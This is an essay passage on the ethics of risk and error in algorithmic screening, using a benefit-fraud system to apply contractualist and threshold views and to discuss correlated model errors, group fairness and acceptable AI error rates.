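Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, adds that the ex post verdict can depend on who makes the decision. In his example, polluted groundwater will cause every Californian to lose a little finger. A chemical would prevent this but give each of the state's 40 million residents an independent one-in-40-million risk of death. There is a 63% chance that at least one Californian will die, but only about a 1% chance that anyone will die in Santa Barbara County, which has 450,000 residents. An ex post contractualist might therefore forbid the state government to use the chemical but allow each county to.

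The same could happen with benefits. Suppose a thousand local offices each ran the system that flags one honest claim in a million. Each office would have about a 1% chance of flagging any honest claim, while a national agency deciding the same claims would almost certainly flag at least one. Dividing the work among offices protects nobody, so a theory that allows the thousand local systems but forbids the national one is mistaken.

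### The doomed and the unlucky

Rüger's main objection to the ex ante view is that it makes too much depend on ignorance. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 made of extra-heavy glass and one of ordinary glass. You have to choose whether the villain shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, where flying glass will leave the hostages slightly disfigured for life. If you can see that a woman called Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that you should save her, because nobody else has nearly as much to lose.

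Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so neither you nor the hostages know who is in which. Each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. If a disfigured life is worth 9.5 out of 10, shooting at that box gives each hostage an expected value of 9.62, and shooting at the others gives 9.52. An ex ante contractualist should therefore let the villain kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger cannot see why someone should die because the boxes are opaque. He also points out that the verdict depends on how many people would suffer the minor injury, which is the kind of adding up that contractualists wanted to avoid.

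This matters for software because its operators can often choose how much to find out. According to Rüger, Frick would allow a vaccine that is useless for some children if testing to identify those children were very expensive. An agency that has never examined which honest claimants its system flags could offer a similar excuse, but that excuse would be weak if an audit were cheap.

Steuwer keeps the ex ante view but separates risks whose outcome is already settled, though unknown to us, from risks that are truly a matter of chance. In one of his cases, a government must release either a hazard that will make a known man, Bob Johnson, lose a leg, or a dust cloud that will kill the one Californian with a certain genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who this Californian is, but the dust is certain to kill that particular person, so the complaint against the dust is not discounted for our ignorance.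 Steuwer would let Bob lose his leg. But if a truly random roulette wheel were to pick the victim, nobody would be doomed in advance and each Californian could complain only of a one-in-40-million risk, so Steuwer would allow the wheel to spin.

Steuwer supports the distinction with a story from the Second World War, which may not be true. Pilots at an air base in the Pacific had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. Under another plan, half of them would have flown one-way missions with more bombs and too little fuel to return, and the other half would not have flown at all. Each pilot's chance of survival would have doubled, but the base rejected the plan. Steuwer thinks the base was right because the plan would have doomed half the pilots. He thinks the plan would have been just as objectionable if nobody had known which planes were carrying the bombs.

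Screening software usually resembles the dust more than the wheel. A typical system gives the same record the same score each time if its settings don't change, so once the claims are in, it is already settled which honest people it will flag. By Steuwer's reasoning, each of them can object to the certainty of losing her payments, not to a risk of one in 2,000. The agency could add real randomness to the scores so that chance helped determine whom it wronged, but the system would then be less accurate and would wrong more people. That seems unlikely to make the policy easier to justify, which suggests that the distinction between certainty and risk matters less than Steuwer thinks.

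### Attempts to combine the two views

Favoring people whose fate is known can mean saving fewer lives, as another of Frick's cases shows. A mining company can either rescue one trapped miner or spend the same money on safety, which would cut the risk of a fatal accident for each of 100 other miners from 3% to 1%. The safety work would save two lives on average, but Frick would rescue the trapped man, because certain death gives him a stronger complaint than an extra two percentage points of risk gives anyone else. With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 lives on average. Frick concedes that the ex ante view goes too far once the number of other miners is large enough, and then appeals to people's well-being as a separate moral reason.

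Rüger replies that ex post contractualists could rescue their own theory in the same way. He also doubts contractualism is worth much if its defenders turn to another theory whenever it gives the wrong answer. A benefit agency faces a similar choice between spending its budget on one wronged claimant's case and spending it on better data that would spare 20 others next year.

Suikkanen tries to solve these problems within contractualism. He judges policies by how people's lives turn out, but lets each person complain about both the harm she suffered and the risk she faced. If somebody plays Russian roulette on you and the gun doesn't fire, you can still complain about the risk. A child who dies after receiving the second vaccine can complain about her death and a 0.1% risk of death, while a child with a paralyzed leg can complain about the paralysis and a 100% risk of it. If risks weigh heavily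 enough, the paralyzed child has the stronger complaint, and the government should choose the second vaccine.

Suikkanen does not say how much weight risks should have. He considers this an advantage, because some version of his view will fit whatever the right verdicts turn out to be. But an agency would have to know the right verdict before it could choose the weight, so the view gives it little guidance. The view also seems to count the paralysis twice, first as a harm and then as the certainty of that harm.

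In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) asks how limited aggregation should deal with risk. Suppose we can either save 100 Texans from certain death or remove a one-in-10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will all die. Protecting New York saves 800 lives on average, but the usual ex ante and ex post views both favor the Texans, the first because each New Yorker's risk is tiny and the second because probably nobody in New York will die even without protection.

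Francis argues for protecting New York in three steps:

1. If a lottery were certain to kill 800 of the eight million New Yorkers, we should stop the lottery instead of saving one identified person. Each New Yorker's one-in-10,000 risk must therefore count for something against a certain death.
2. The importance of one person's risk cannot depend on how many others share it, or on whether they would all die together.
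3. The same risks must therefore still count when either all the New Yorkers will die or none will.

Francis can also use the second step to object to the ex post view. Suppose 99 million people each hold one ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets, and the holder of the winning ticket dies. We can either cancel the lottery or save 99 million other people from broken fingers. An ex post contractualist would cancel the lottery, because somebody will almost certainly die. But if only one man held a ticket, nearly everyone would prevent the broken fingers. On the ex post view, his risk therefore matters more when other people face the same risk, though his own position is the same.

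On Francis's theory, a small risk of death is serious enough to count against a certain death, but not to stop other people's minor harms from counting. The theory therefore favors sparing enough Texans a migraine over saving one randomly chosen Californian's life. Francis accepts this and compares it with making in-flight entertainment systems. A rough estimate, based on their share of the world economy, is that making them may cause between 100 and 330 deaths a year through air pollution. Few people think we must stop making them, but that may be only because few have thought about the deaths, so the example does more to explain the verdict than to justify it.

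### Who gains and who takes the risk

The argument for the second vaccine worked because the children who faced the risk also gained from the vaccine. To see whether the same is true of the benefit policy, suppose again that a fraudulent claim costs $2,000 and that wrongly stopping an honest claim is ten times as bad, equivalent to $20,000 of harm.

| | Current setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
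| Chance that an honest claimant loses her payments | 1% | 0.05% |
| Expected harm to each honest claimant | $200 | $10 |
| Total expected harm to honest claimants | $1,980 million | $99 million |
| Fraud prevented | $180 million | $120 million |
| Gain for each of 40 million taxpayers, if they share the savings | $4.50 | $3 |
| Gain for each of 9.9 million honest claimants, if they share the savings | $18 | $12 |

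At the stricter setting, total savings exceed total harm. But if the savings go to taxpayers and the claimants pay no tax, each claimant bears $10 of expected harm so that each taxpayer can gain $3. The claimant has the stronger complaint, so an ex ante contractualist would reject the policy. If the agency instead used the savings to raise benefits, each honest claimant would gain $12 and risk $10, so the policy would be in all their interests. At the current setting, no way of sharing the savings could make the policy worthwhile for them.

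An ex post contractualist would reject the stricter setting either way, because a $12 gain is trivial compared with the loss of someone's income. Francis's theory would allow the stricter setting either way. Unlike ordinary limited aggregation, it compares the $3 saving with the $10 of harm each claimant can expect beforehand, so the savings count, and they total more than the expected harm.

The calculation assumes that all honest claimants face the same risk. Someone with irregular wages or an unusual household may face a much higher one, and for her the extra $12 could be a bad bargain even if the average claimant benefits.

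### Paying the people who lose

If the savings go to someone else, the agency could still compensate the people it wrongs. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, considers people who live under flight paths but never fly. One of them, an Amish farmer named Jeb, loses an arm to debris from a passing plane. Ten million people in his position each face a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of such an injury, so we can expect about ten victims. If $500,000 would fully make up for the injury, we could pay each victim that amount or pay everyone under the flight paths 50 cents in advance.

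Beforehand, either scheme is worth 50 cents to each person. Ex ante contractualists therefore have no reason to prefer paying the victims, and they should prefer an advance payment of a dollar over either scheme. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb, after he has lost his arm, that he already got his dollar.

An ex ante contractualist might reply that people dislike risk or fear ending up as uncompensated victims. Endörfer answers that a slightly larger advance payment would make up for that. The contractualist might also reply that we have a general duty to help injured people. If this duty only requires driving Jeb to a hospital, the result is still callous. If it requires giving him the equivalent of $500,000, the ex post view would allow air travel too, so the ex ante view would lose its main advantage.

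The objection has less force when the budget is fixed. For $99 million, the benefit agency could give each honest claimant $10 in advance or give $20,000 to each person whose payments it wrongly stops. Giving $20,000 to someone who cannot pay her rent does more good than giving $10 each to 2,000 people who can. An ex ante contractualist who measures well-being instead of dollars would therefore also compensate the victims.

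Endörfer supports something like Yunmeng Cai's principle that nobody may impose such a risk without guaranteeing compensation that reasonably reduces the victims' harm. This partly answers Fried's charge that the ex post view would forbid nearly everything. If Jeb receives full compensation, he no longer has the strongest complaint, and air travel can continue. Money cannot make up for a death, but an ex post contractualist can still allow a deadly risk that prevents more deaths than it causes. For example, ambulances may ignore traffic rules if this saves two people for each person they run over. Some risks remain wrong even with compensation, such as playing Russian roulette with a stranger's legs.

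At the stricter setting, the benefit agency could afford to compensate everyone it wronged, paying $99 million and keeping $21 million of its savings. At the current setting, it would owe $1.98 billion and save only $180 million, so a duty to compensate would force it to stop using that setting. Compensation has limits here too, because the agency can pay only the people it knows it has wronged, and $20,000 may come too late for a family that has already lost its home.

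### Duties that apply above a threshold of certainty

A different approach begins with duties that no amount of good can outweigh. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to punish someone knowing that he is innocent. Huemer (2010) asks in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* how sure of guilt a court must be. If the slightest doubt forbids punishment, courts can never punish anyone, but if the duty applies only when the court is certain that the defendant is innocent, it will hardly ever apply. The obvious solution is to set a threshold of certainty between these extremes.

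Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a problem for such thresholds with an example that Tarsney restates in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can prevent each avalanche only by shooting the skier. You may shoot a skier who is trying to kill people, but not an innocent one. Suppose the threshold is 95% and you are 95% sure that each skier is guilty. The threshold then permits each shooting individually. But you can be only about 90% sure that both skiers are guilty, so it seems that you may not shoot both.

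Huemer thinks this violates the basic principle that if you may do each of two things whether or not you do the other, you may do both. The problem gets worse as the number of cases grows. With 14 skiers, each 95% likely to be guilty, the chance that all of them are guilty is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%, so you would be more likely than not to kill at least one innocent person. The benefit agency stops 64,950 claims at its stricter setting, and some of those claims are certain to be honest.

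Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch reply that the paradox disappears, and you may shoot both skiers, if the duty depends on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to the 5% chance that you are wrong about him. Nobody can object to the 10% chance that you are wrong about at least one of the two, because a pair of skiers is not a person with rights of its own.

This seems to be the best answer to the charge of inconsistency. It means a large agency and a small one can use the same threshold, as in Kaplan's formula. But it does not show that the number of victims is unimportant. If each person can object only to the chance of a mistake about her, an agency that wrongs five people and one that wrongs 5,000 may respect everyone's rights equally well. The second still does a thousand times as much harm, and that needs a separate justification.

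Tarsney derives a threshold from a rule of rational choice called stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint her house this afternoon, but you would enjoy going to a game more. Assume that keeping a promise is better than any enjoyment and that breaking one is worse than any boredom. Painting dominates the game if the chance that you promised is at least 50%. Below 50%, the game is more likely than painting to turn out at least as well as an enjoyable, guilt-free afternoon, so painting no longer dominates.

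A threshold of 50% is much too low for punishment. Tarsney accepts that a judge should not ignore a 49% chance that the defendant is innocent, and he leaves room for stricter rules. He answers the skier paradox by assessing each choice separately. He argues that people who believe in such duties do not trade one violation against another, so they have no reason to work out the combined risk of several choices. On his view, if each shot is permissible on its own, taking both is also permissible.

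Tarsney's view runs into difficulty when you can stop the skiers only by shooting both with a single bullet. You then have one choice with a 10% chance of killing an innocent person, and Tarsney admits that his view would forbid it. Yet he would allow you to kill both with the same bullet if you could also have shot each skier separately. Similarly, a benefit agency that could override its software for each claim would face 64,950 separate choices, most of which might be permissible. If the software stopped either all the flagged claims or none, the agency would have only one choice, which would be certain to harm innocent people. Whether the policy was permissible could therefore depend on whether the agency could override individual decisions, even if it never did.

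Huemer's own example is harder to answer. Any criminal justice system that punishes people without absolute certainty of their guilt will almost certainly punish some innocent people. If knowingly punishing an innocent person is always wrong, it seems wrong to set up such a system. One might reply that the state foresees these mistakes but doesn't intend them. Huemer answers that this leaves the original question open, because a court does intend to punish the defendant before it and still needs to know how sure of his guilt it must be.

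Someone who shares Anscombe's view therefore has to give up criminal courts or accept a more modest duty not to punish anyone without being sure enough of that person's guilt. Almost everybody would choose the more modest duty. An agency that accepts it can be certain that it will wrong someone and still do its duty to each claimant, if its evidence against each one is good enough. An average of 92% across all the stopped claims does not meet that condition, because the evidence against some of them may be much weaker.

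### A small risk repeated over a lifetime

In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach describes a version of the threshold problem that develops over time. Every week a society can take a small risk of causing a child to live in torture, in return for a large benefit to everyone else. Each week's risk is below the threshold, but the combined risk eventually exceeds it. Lee-Stronach proves that the problem affects every theory that allows some risks, forbids some acts that might turn out to be harmless, and judges an act only by its own risks. Such a theory can permit each act in a series but forbid a single act that carries the same total risk as the series. A theory can avoid this if it compares an act with the available alternatives, for example by requiring the least wrongful one.

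Repeated risks are easier to assess when they fall on the same person. If an honest claimant faces a 1% risk of a wrongful flag each year for 40 years, she has a 33% chance of at least one wrongful flag (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). It doesn't help the agency to reply that sets of people have no rights, because she faces the whole 33% herself and can object to all of it. At the stricter setting, her lifetime risk is about 2%. To keep it to 1%, the agency would have to flag no more than about one honest claim in 4,000 each year.

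A lifetime is also the more natural period for a contractualist to consider because, as Suikkanen notes, contractualists compare general principles for people to live under rather than single decisions. Some bargains remain worthwhile when repeated. If the agency returns its savings to claimants, an honest claimant gains $12 and risks $10 every year, and after 40 years she is still ahead on average. But a person who will claim for most of her life has reason to worry about a 1% risk, so an official who defends the current setting by saying that hardly anyone need worry is wrong about her.

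These figures depend on each year's result being independent of the last. If the software flagged the same honest people every year, it would flag 1% of honest people forty times and the other 99% never.

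## Checking whether the same people are wronged each time

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 5% of good applicants, and everyone applies to all ten. If the employers' mistakes are independent, about 40% of good applicants are wrongly rejected at least once, but only about 1% are wrongly rejected three or more times. The chance that all ten employers reject the same good applicant is about one in ten trillion. If all ten use the same model, the average error rate is still 5%, but the same 5% of good applicants are rejected by all ten employers and the rest are never wrongly rejected.

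The benefit agency's errors can build up over time in the same two ways. If the same people claim every year at the current setting, the system produces 990,000 false positives in ten years. If the errors are independent, about 947,000 people are wrongly flagged, most of them only once. If the system repeats its mistakes, 99,000 people are wrongly flagged ten times each. The annual error rate would be the same in both cases, so the agency can tell them apart only by linking each claimant's results across years.

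### How shared systems concentrate errors

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, use the term "outcome homogenization" for cases where particular people or groups get a bad outcome from every decision-maker they deal with. They measure it by comparing the overlap in failures with what chance would produce:

homogenization = share of people whom every system fails ÷ product of the systems' separate failure rates

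If two employers share a model that wrongly rejects 5% of good applicants, both reject the same 5%, whereas independent errors would overlap for only 0.25%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a ratio of 20, where 1 would mean no more overlap than chance. The ratio lets an agency compare accurate systems with inaccurate ones, but it can rise while fewer people are harmed. Two employers sharing a model with a 1% error rate would score 100, though they would shut out only a fifth as many good applicants. An agency therefore needs to know the number of people affected as well as the ratio.

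To test whether sharing training data makes models fail the same people, Bommasani and colleagues trained simple models on credit and census records to predict things like whether someone had a job or health insurance. They compared models for different tasks trained on the same people's records with models each trained on different people from the same population. Error rates were nearly identical, but the models that shared records generally failed more of the same people. There were exceptions, and the difference shrank as the training samples grew. In the census data, the overlap in failures was also greater for individuals than for racial groups, where it was close to chance. An audit that only compares groups could therefore miss people whom every system fails.

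Sharing a large pretrained model had less predictable effects. In a test on photographs of celebrities, the failures of systems built on the same pretrained model overlapped less than those of systems trained from scratch. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suspect that the pretrained model's much broader training kept the systems from picking up quirks of the celebrity photographs. A common supplier is therefore a reason to check for repeated errors, but it doesn't prove that they occur.

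Algorithmic monoculture, the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers, can also hurt the decision-makers themselves. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) describes two hypothetical firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list. A firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or buy a more accurate ranking from an algorithm, which gives both firms the same list.

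If both firms use the algorithm, the second to choose always gets the second name on the list. If both use recruiters, the recruiters' errors are independent, so the second firm's favorite is often still available. When the algorithm is only slightly more accurate than the recruiters, this independence helps the firms more than the extra accuracy does. Yet each firm can do better by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other does, because the more accurate list gives it a better pick when it chooses first. Its switch also leaves weaker candidates for its rival, but the switching firm doesn't bear that loss. Both firms therefore switch and together hire worse people than before. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on how rankings go wrong, there is an algorithm with this effect for every level of human accuracy. A nearly perfect algorithm would not have this effect,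 because the second name on its list would almost always be the second-best candidate.

The loss in total welfare may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on this loss for a related kind of hiring market, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to total welfare. But a small total loss can still include a very large loss for the people whom nobody hires.

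### When repeated exclusion wrongs someone

Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish but does not usually wrong the people he turns away. They call a decision arbitrary when it fails to serve the decision-maker's own aims. A lender with a useless credit test loses money, but applicants have no general right to a lender that pursues profit competently.

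Creel and Hellman think this changes when one algorithm, or several built on the same data, shuts someone out of much of the job or credit market. Losing so many opportunities is a serious harm that needs a justification. An arbitrary rule has none, since it doesn't even benefit the people who use it. A rule that serves their aims has some justification, though perhaps not enough. They add that a system can pass the standard tests of fairness between groups and still keep misjudging the same individuals.

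Their tolerance of isolated mistakes does little to excuse the benefit agency. They accept that other rights can entitle people to non-arbitrary decisions, as in criminal justice, and an honest claimant has a right to her benefit. A rejected job applicant can also try another employer, but a claimant has no other agency to turn to, so one faulty rule is enough to exclude her completely.

### How often AI models make the same mistake

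Using models from different companies may not prevent the same people from being wronged each time. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, with more answer options per question, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

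Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score real resumes against job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top-scoring quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each used a different model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of the 20% may have been poor candidates, so the simulation does not measure how many were wrongly excluded.

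A second simulation seemed to favor monoculture. Each firm could hire only one person, and applicants who found a job liked it more, on average, when all the firms used the same model, because the favored applicants had more offers to choose from. But this average leaves out everyone who found no job. The result also depends on a fixed number of jobs, so that someone else gets the job a wrongly rejected applicant loses. Benefit payments don't work this way, because when an agency wrongly stops one, no other claimant receives it.

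Later studies have looked at larger groups of models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli converts this overlap into a number of independent votes:

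effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models at that correlation could never raise this above about 2.6. Panels of people were worth between four and six, though using the majority human view as the right answer may have inflated that figure.

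The pattern also appears in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Someone who consulted all three models would learn little more than by consulting one.

Comparing models two at a time can still misjudge how many people every model fails. Suppose three employers each reject half of all good applicants, and any two of them both reject a quarter. All three might then reject an eighth of good applicants, or a quarter. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model based on the correlation between each pair predicted 2.3%. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise estimate, but the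 gap shows why an auditor should count the people whom every system fails instead of inferring the number from pairs.

These studies used test questions and simulated hiring, so they cannot show how many people real systems reject everywhere. Greater accuracy can reduce that number even if the remaining errors overlap more. For example, two models that each fail 5% of people and share 40% of their failures both fail the same 2% of people, while two that each fail 1% and share 80% of their failures both fail the same 0.8%.

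The evidence matters most for an agency that buys a second model to check the first. If the second model wrongly flags 1% of honest claims and its errors are independent of the first model's, it would also flag 990 of the 99,000 honest claimants the first model flagged. If it repeats 60% of the first model's mistakes, it would flag 59,400 of them.

### Shared human errors and mass exonerations

People make correlated mistakes too. Bommasani and colleagues point out that hiring managers often agree, because their companies want similar employees or because the managers share prejudices. But in a study they cite, 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant whom one firm treated unfairly might have done better at another.

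Software can copy human prejudice and apply it more uniformly than people do. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, using its staff's past choices as training data. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the staff had done so. It applied this existing bias to every application without adding a new one.

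A consistent error should at least be easier to find and correct. An auditor can submit the same application twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and see whether the program's answer changes. The same test on a human selector would need many repetitions, because people's decisions vary for other reasons. Correcting the program improves every later decision, whereas retraining one prejudiced selector doesn't change how the others decide.

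Criminal justice has older examples in which one corrupt or faulty source tainted many convictions and authorities cleared the defendants together, which is called a group exoneration. Annie Dookhan, a chemist at a Massachusetts state laboratory, reported that samples contained illegal drugs without properly testing them. In 2017 the state's highest court dismissed more than 21,000 drug cases that relied on her work. Many of the defendants may have been guilty, but the courts could no longer trust the evidence against them. In Britain, the Post Office's Horizon accounting software reported shortfalls that did not exist, and courts convicted hundreds of people who ran local branches. Parliament overturned hundreds of those convictions at once in 2024.

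Once investigators had exposed the cause of the errors, the authorities could clear more people than any case-by-case review could have. But exposing it took years, partly because each conviction looked like a separate case with its own evidence. Consistency makes an error easier to find only if someone checks the results against a different source, since a second Horizon report would have confirmed the first.

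### Randomization as a remedy

Creel and Hellman recommend making such systems less uniform, partly by building randomness into them. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that when not everyone with a claim to something can have it, a lottery respects each claim by giving everyone a chance. Randomness also lets decision-makers learn about people they would otherwise always reject.

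Suppose the ten employers keep their shared model, but each interviews a random fifth of the applicants whom the model rejects. The chance that a wrongly rejected applicant still gets no interview is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the share of good applicants shut out everywhere falls from 5% to about 0.5%. However, each employer also interviews a fifth of the unsuitable applicants. It could interview fewer of them by drawing only from people who just missed the cutoff, but this would not help a good applicant whom the model scored very low.

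Randomization works less well for benefits, because every honest claimant is entitled to payment and there is nothing to ration. Flagging different honest people each year would spread the errors without reducing them, which is not always better. If each missed payment hurts more than the last because savings run out, it is better for 947,000 people to lose about one payment each than for 99,000 to lose ten. But if people lose their homes after the first missed payment and later ones add little harm, spreading the errors would make nearly ten times as many people homeless.

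More simply, when a caseworker clears a claimant, the agency's system could record the facts that caused the flag and ignore those facts until they change. Even if the software would otherwise repeat every error, most of the 99,000 people would then suffer one wrongful flag instead of ten, as long as someone caught the first mistake.

### Unequal error rates between groups

A system can also make more mistakes about one group than another. Suppose self-employed people file a third of the 10 million benefit claims and employees file the rest, and that 2% of the self-employed claims and 0.5% of the employee claims are fraudulent. The system catches 90% of the fraud in each group, and its totals are the same as before.

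| | Self-employed | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| Honest claims flagged | 66,000 | 33,000 |
| False discovery rate | 52% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 2.0% | 0.5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, yet an honest self-employed claimant is four times as likely to be flagged as an honest employee. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) explains why this is hard to avoid. If scores are calibrated, meaning that a given score implies the same probability in every group, a single threshold produces a higher false positive rate in the group with the higher base rate. To equalize the rates, the agency would have to demand stronger evidence against self-employed people or accept weaker evidence against employees.

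This conflict became well known through COMPAS, the tool that scores defendants in Broward County. ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had labeled 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. The tool's makers replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both races. Both were right, because 51% of black defendants were rearrested, compared with 39% of white defendants.

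Long argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. He imagines a teacher who grades two sections of a course the same way, and in each section 80% of the B grades are correct. In the first section, 20 students deserve an A and two wrongly get a B, an error rate of 10%. In the second, only ten deserve an A and four wrongly get a B, a rate of 40%. Filbert, one of the four, complains that his section was treated unfairly. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in the other section, because a B there would also have had a 20% chance of being wrong.

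Equalizing false positive rates can also hurt the group it is meant to protect. If officials used COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of rearrest, equalizing them would require a higher threshold for black defendants, so fewer of them would get the money. Long would set thresholds according to how much harm errors do. If detention does more damage to black defendants and their communities, that could justify a higher threshold for detaining them, regardless of base rates.

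The argument from Filbert works because the teacher looks only at the paper, which would be the same in either section. It is weaker if the benefit system treats self-employment itself as a sign of fraud. An honest self-employed claimant would then get a lower fraud score as an employee with otherwise identical records, so she has a reason to prefer the other group even if the scores are calibrated.

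Calibration can also permit extreme differences. Menghani, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact*, imagine one group whose members each have a 51% chance of reoffending and another whose members each have a 49% chance. With a threshold of 50%, the false positive rate is 100% in the first group and zero in the second. They propose a limit:

difference in false positive rates ≤ λ × difference in average risk

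The average risk covers only people who turn out to be innocent. The decision-maker should set λ lower the more it objects to unequal error rates compared with errors themselves. If λ is zero, no group may have a higher false positive rate than the rest. In the example, a difference of two percentage points in risk produces a 100-point difference in error rates, so the policy would pass only if λ were at least 50.

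This proposal is most persuasive when people's risks are close to the threshold. If the two errors are equally bad, releasing someone with a 51% chance of reoffending is only slightly worse than detaining him, so reducing the gap in error rates does little harm. When the risks are far apart, equal error rates would require many more harmful decisions, and Long's objection is stronger.

Both sides need accurate base rates. As Long notes, COMPAS predicts rearrest, which depends on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes. Similarly, if fraud inspectors have always investigated self-employed people more closely, the agency's records will exaggerate how much more fraud self-employed people commit. The scores would look calibrated against those records but would overestimate this group's risk.

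Software for detecting AI-written text has shown a gap in error rates that differences in base rates can hardly explain. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native English speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly labeled 61% of the essays as AI-written, but made few such mistakes with essays by American eighth-graders. All seven wrongly flagged the same 18 essays, whereas independent errors would have produced only about three such cases. Many detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a narrower range of words. Long's argument does not excuse the gap, because a flag would be equally reliable in both groups only if non-native writers used AI far more often than native ones.

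The 61% figure describes early detectors and is not a guide to current ones. In 2024 Yang Jiang and colleagues at ETS, which runs the GRE exam for graduate admissions, built detectors for GRE essays and found near-perfect accuracy with no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. The earlier gap therefore seems to have come from the design of the detectors, not from anything unavoidable about second-language writing. But a detector built for one exam may perform differently on ordinary coursework, so a university should test any detector on essays that it knows its own students wrote without AI. The test should include several essays by each student, because a student whose natural style triggers the detector once is likely to trigger it again, and a teacher may mistake the repeated flags for stronger evidence of AI use.

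## Choosing between human performance and a stricter standard for AI

A fraud system that wrongly flags 1% of honest claims may still make fewer such errors than the caseworkers it replaces. Suppose the average caseworker would wrongly flag 2% of honest claims and the best caseworker 0.5%. An official could require the software to match either rate. She could instead set a fixed limit, such as one honest claim in 2,000, because she thinks claimants should not bear a higher risk whether a person or software makes the decision.

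| Benchmark | Highest false positive rate allowed | Honest claims wrongly flagged, out of 9.9 million |
|---|---|---|
| Average caseworker | 2% | 198,000 |
| Best caseworker | 0.5% | 49,500 |
| Fixed limit | 0.05% | 4,950 |

At its current setting, the system wrongly flags 99,000 honest claims, so it beats the average caseworker but not the best one. The stricter setting meets the fixed limit but catches only 60% of fraud, while the average caseworker might catch 70%, so the official has to compare both kinds of error. If wrongly flagging an honest claim counts as 10 times as harmful as missing a fraudulent one, the stricter setting does 89,500 units of harm, and average caseworkers would do about two million.

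An average can also hide large differences between the people who now make the decisions. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* compares 21 magistrates who decide bail in Harris County, Texas. Different magistrates made the same ruling in similar cases only about 55% of the time, and two of them disagreed in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger. Software that matched the average magistrate would help defendants who would have faced a harsh one and hurt those who would have faced a lenient one.

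### What people demand of AI

When a Copenhagen hospital began using AI to assess knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, the software misjudged the first patient. This led the team responsible to ask staff at a morning conference in February 2022 how many mistakes they would accept from AI and from humans. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) report that the 44 people in the analysis would on average accept errors in 6.8% of AI assessments and 11.3% of human ones. The team excluded a 45th person, who would have accepted 80% from AI and 30% from humans. Including that answer would have raised the averages to about 8.4% and 11.7%.

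The poll was informal, and the respondents included secretaries and administrators as well as radiologists. Their 6.8% limit for AI was also lower than the error rates measured for both human readers and the software. In earlier tests against experts, human readers made mistakes in 10% to 14% of knee assessments and the same software in 13%.

*Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish survey sent in 2025 to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults. Replies came from 45% of the physicians and 31% of the other adults. In one scenario, a nurse assessing patients with chest pain refers 84 of every 100 emergencies, but also 66 of every 100 patients who don't need referral. Physicians wanted an AI system to catch 95 of every 100 emergencies, and the other adults wanted it to catch all of them. Both groups wanted needless referrals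 to fall from 66 to 50 per 100.

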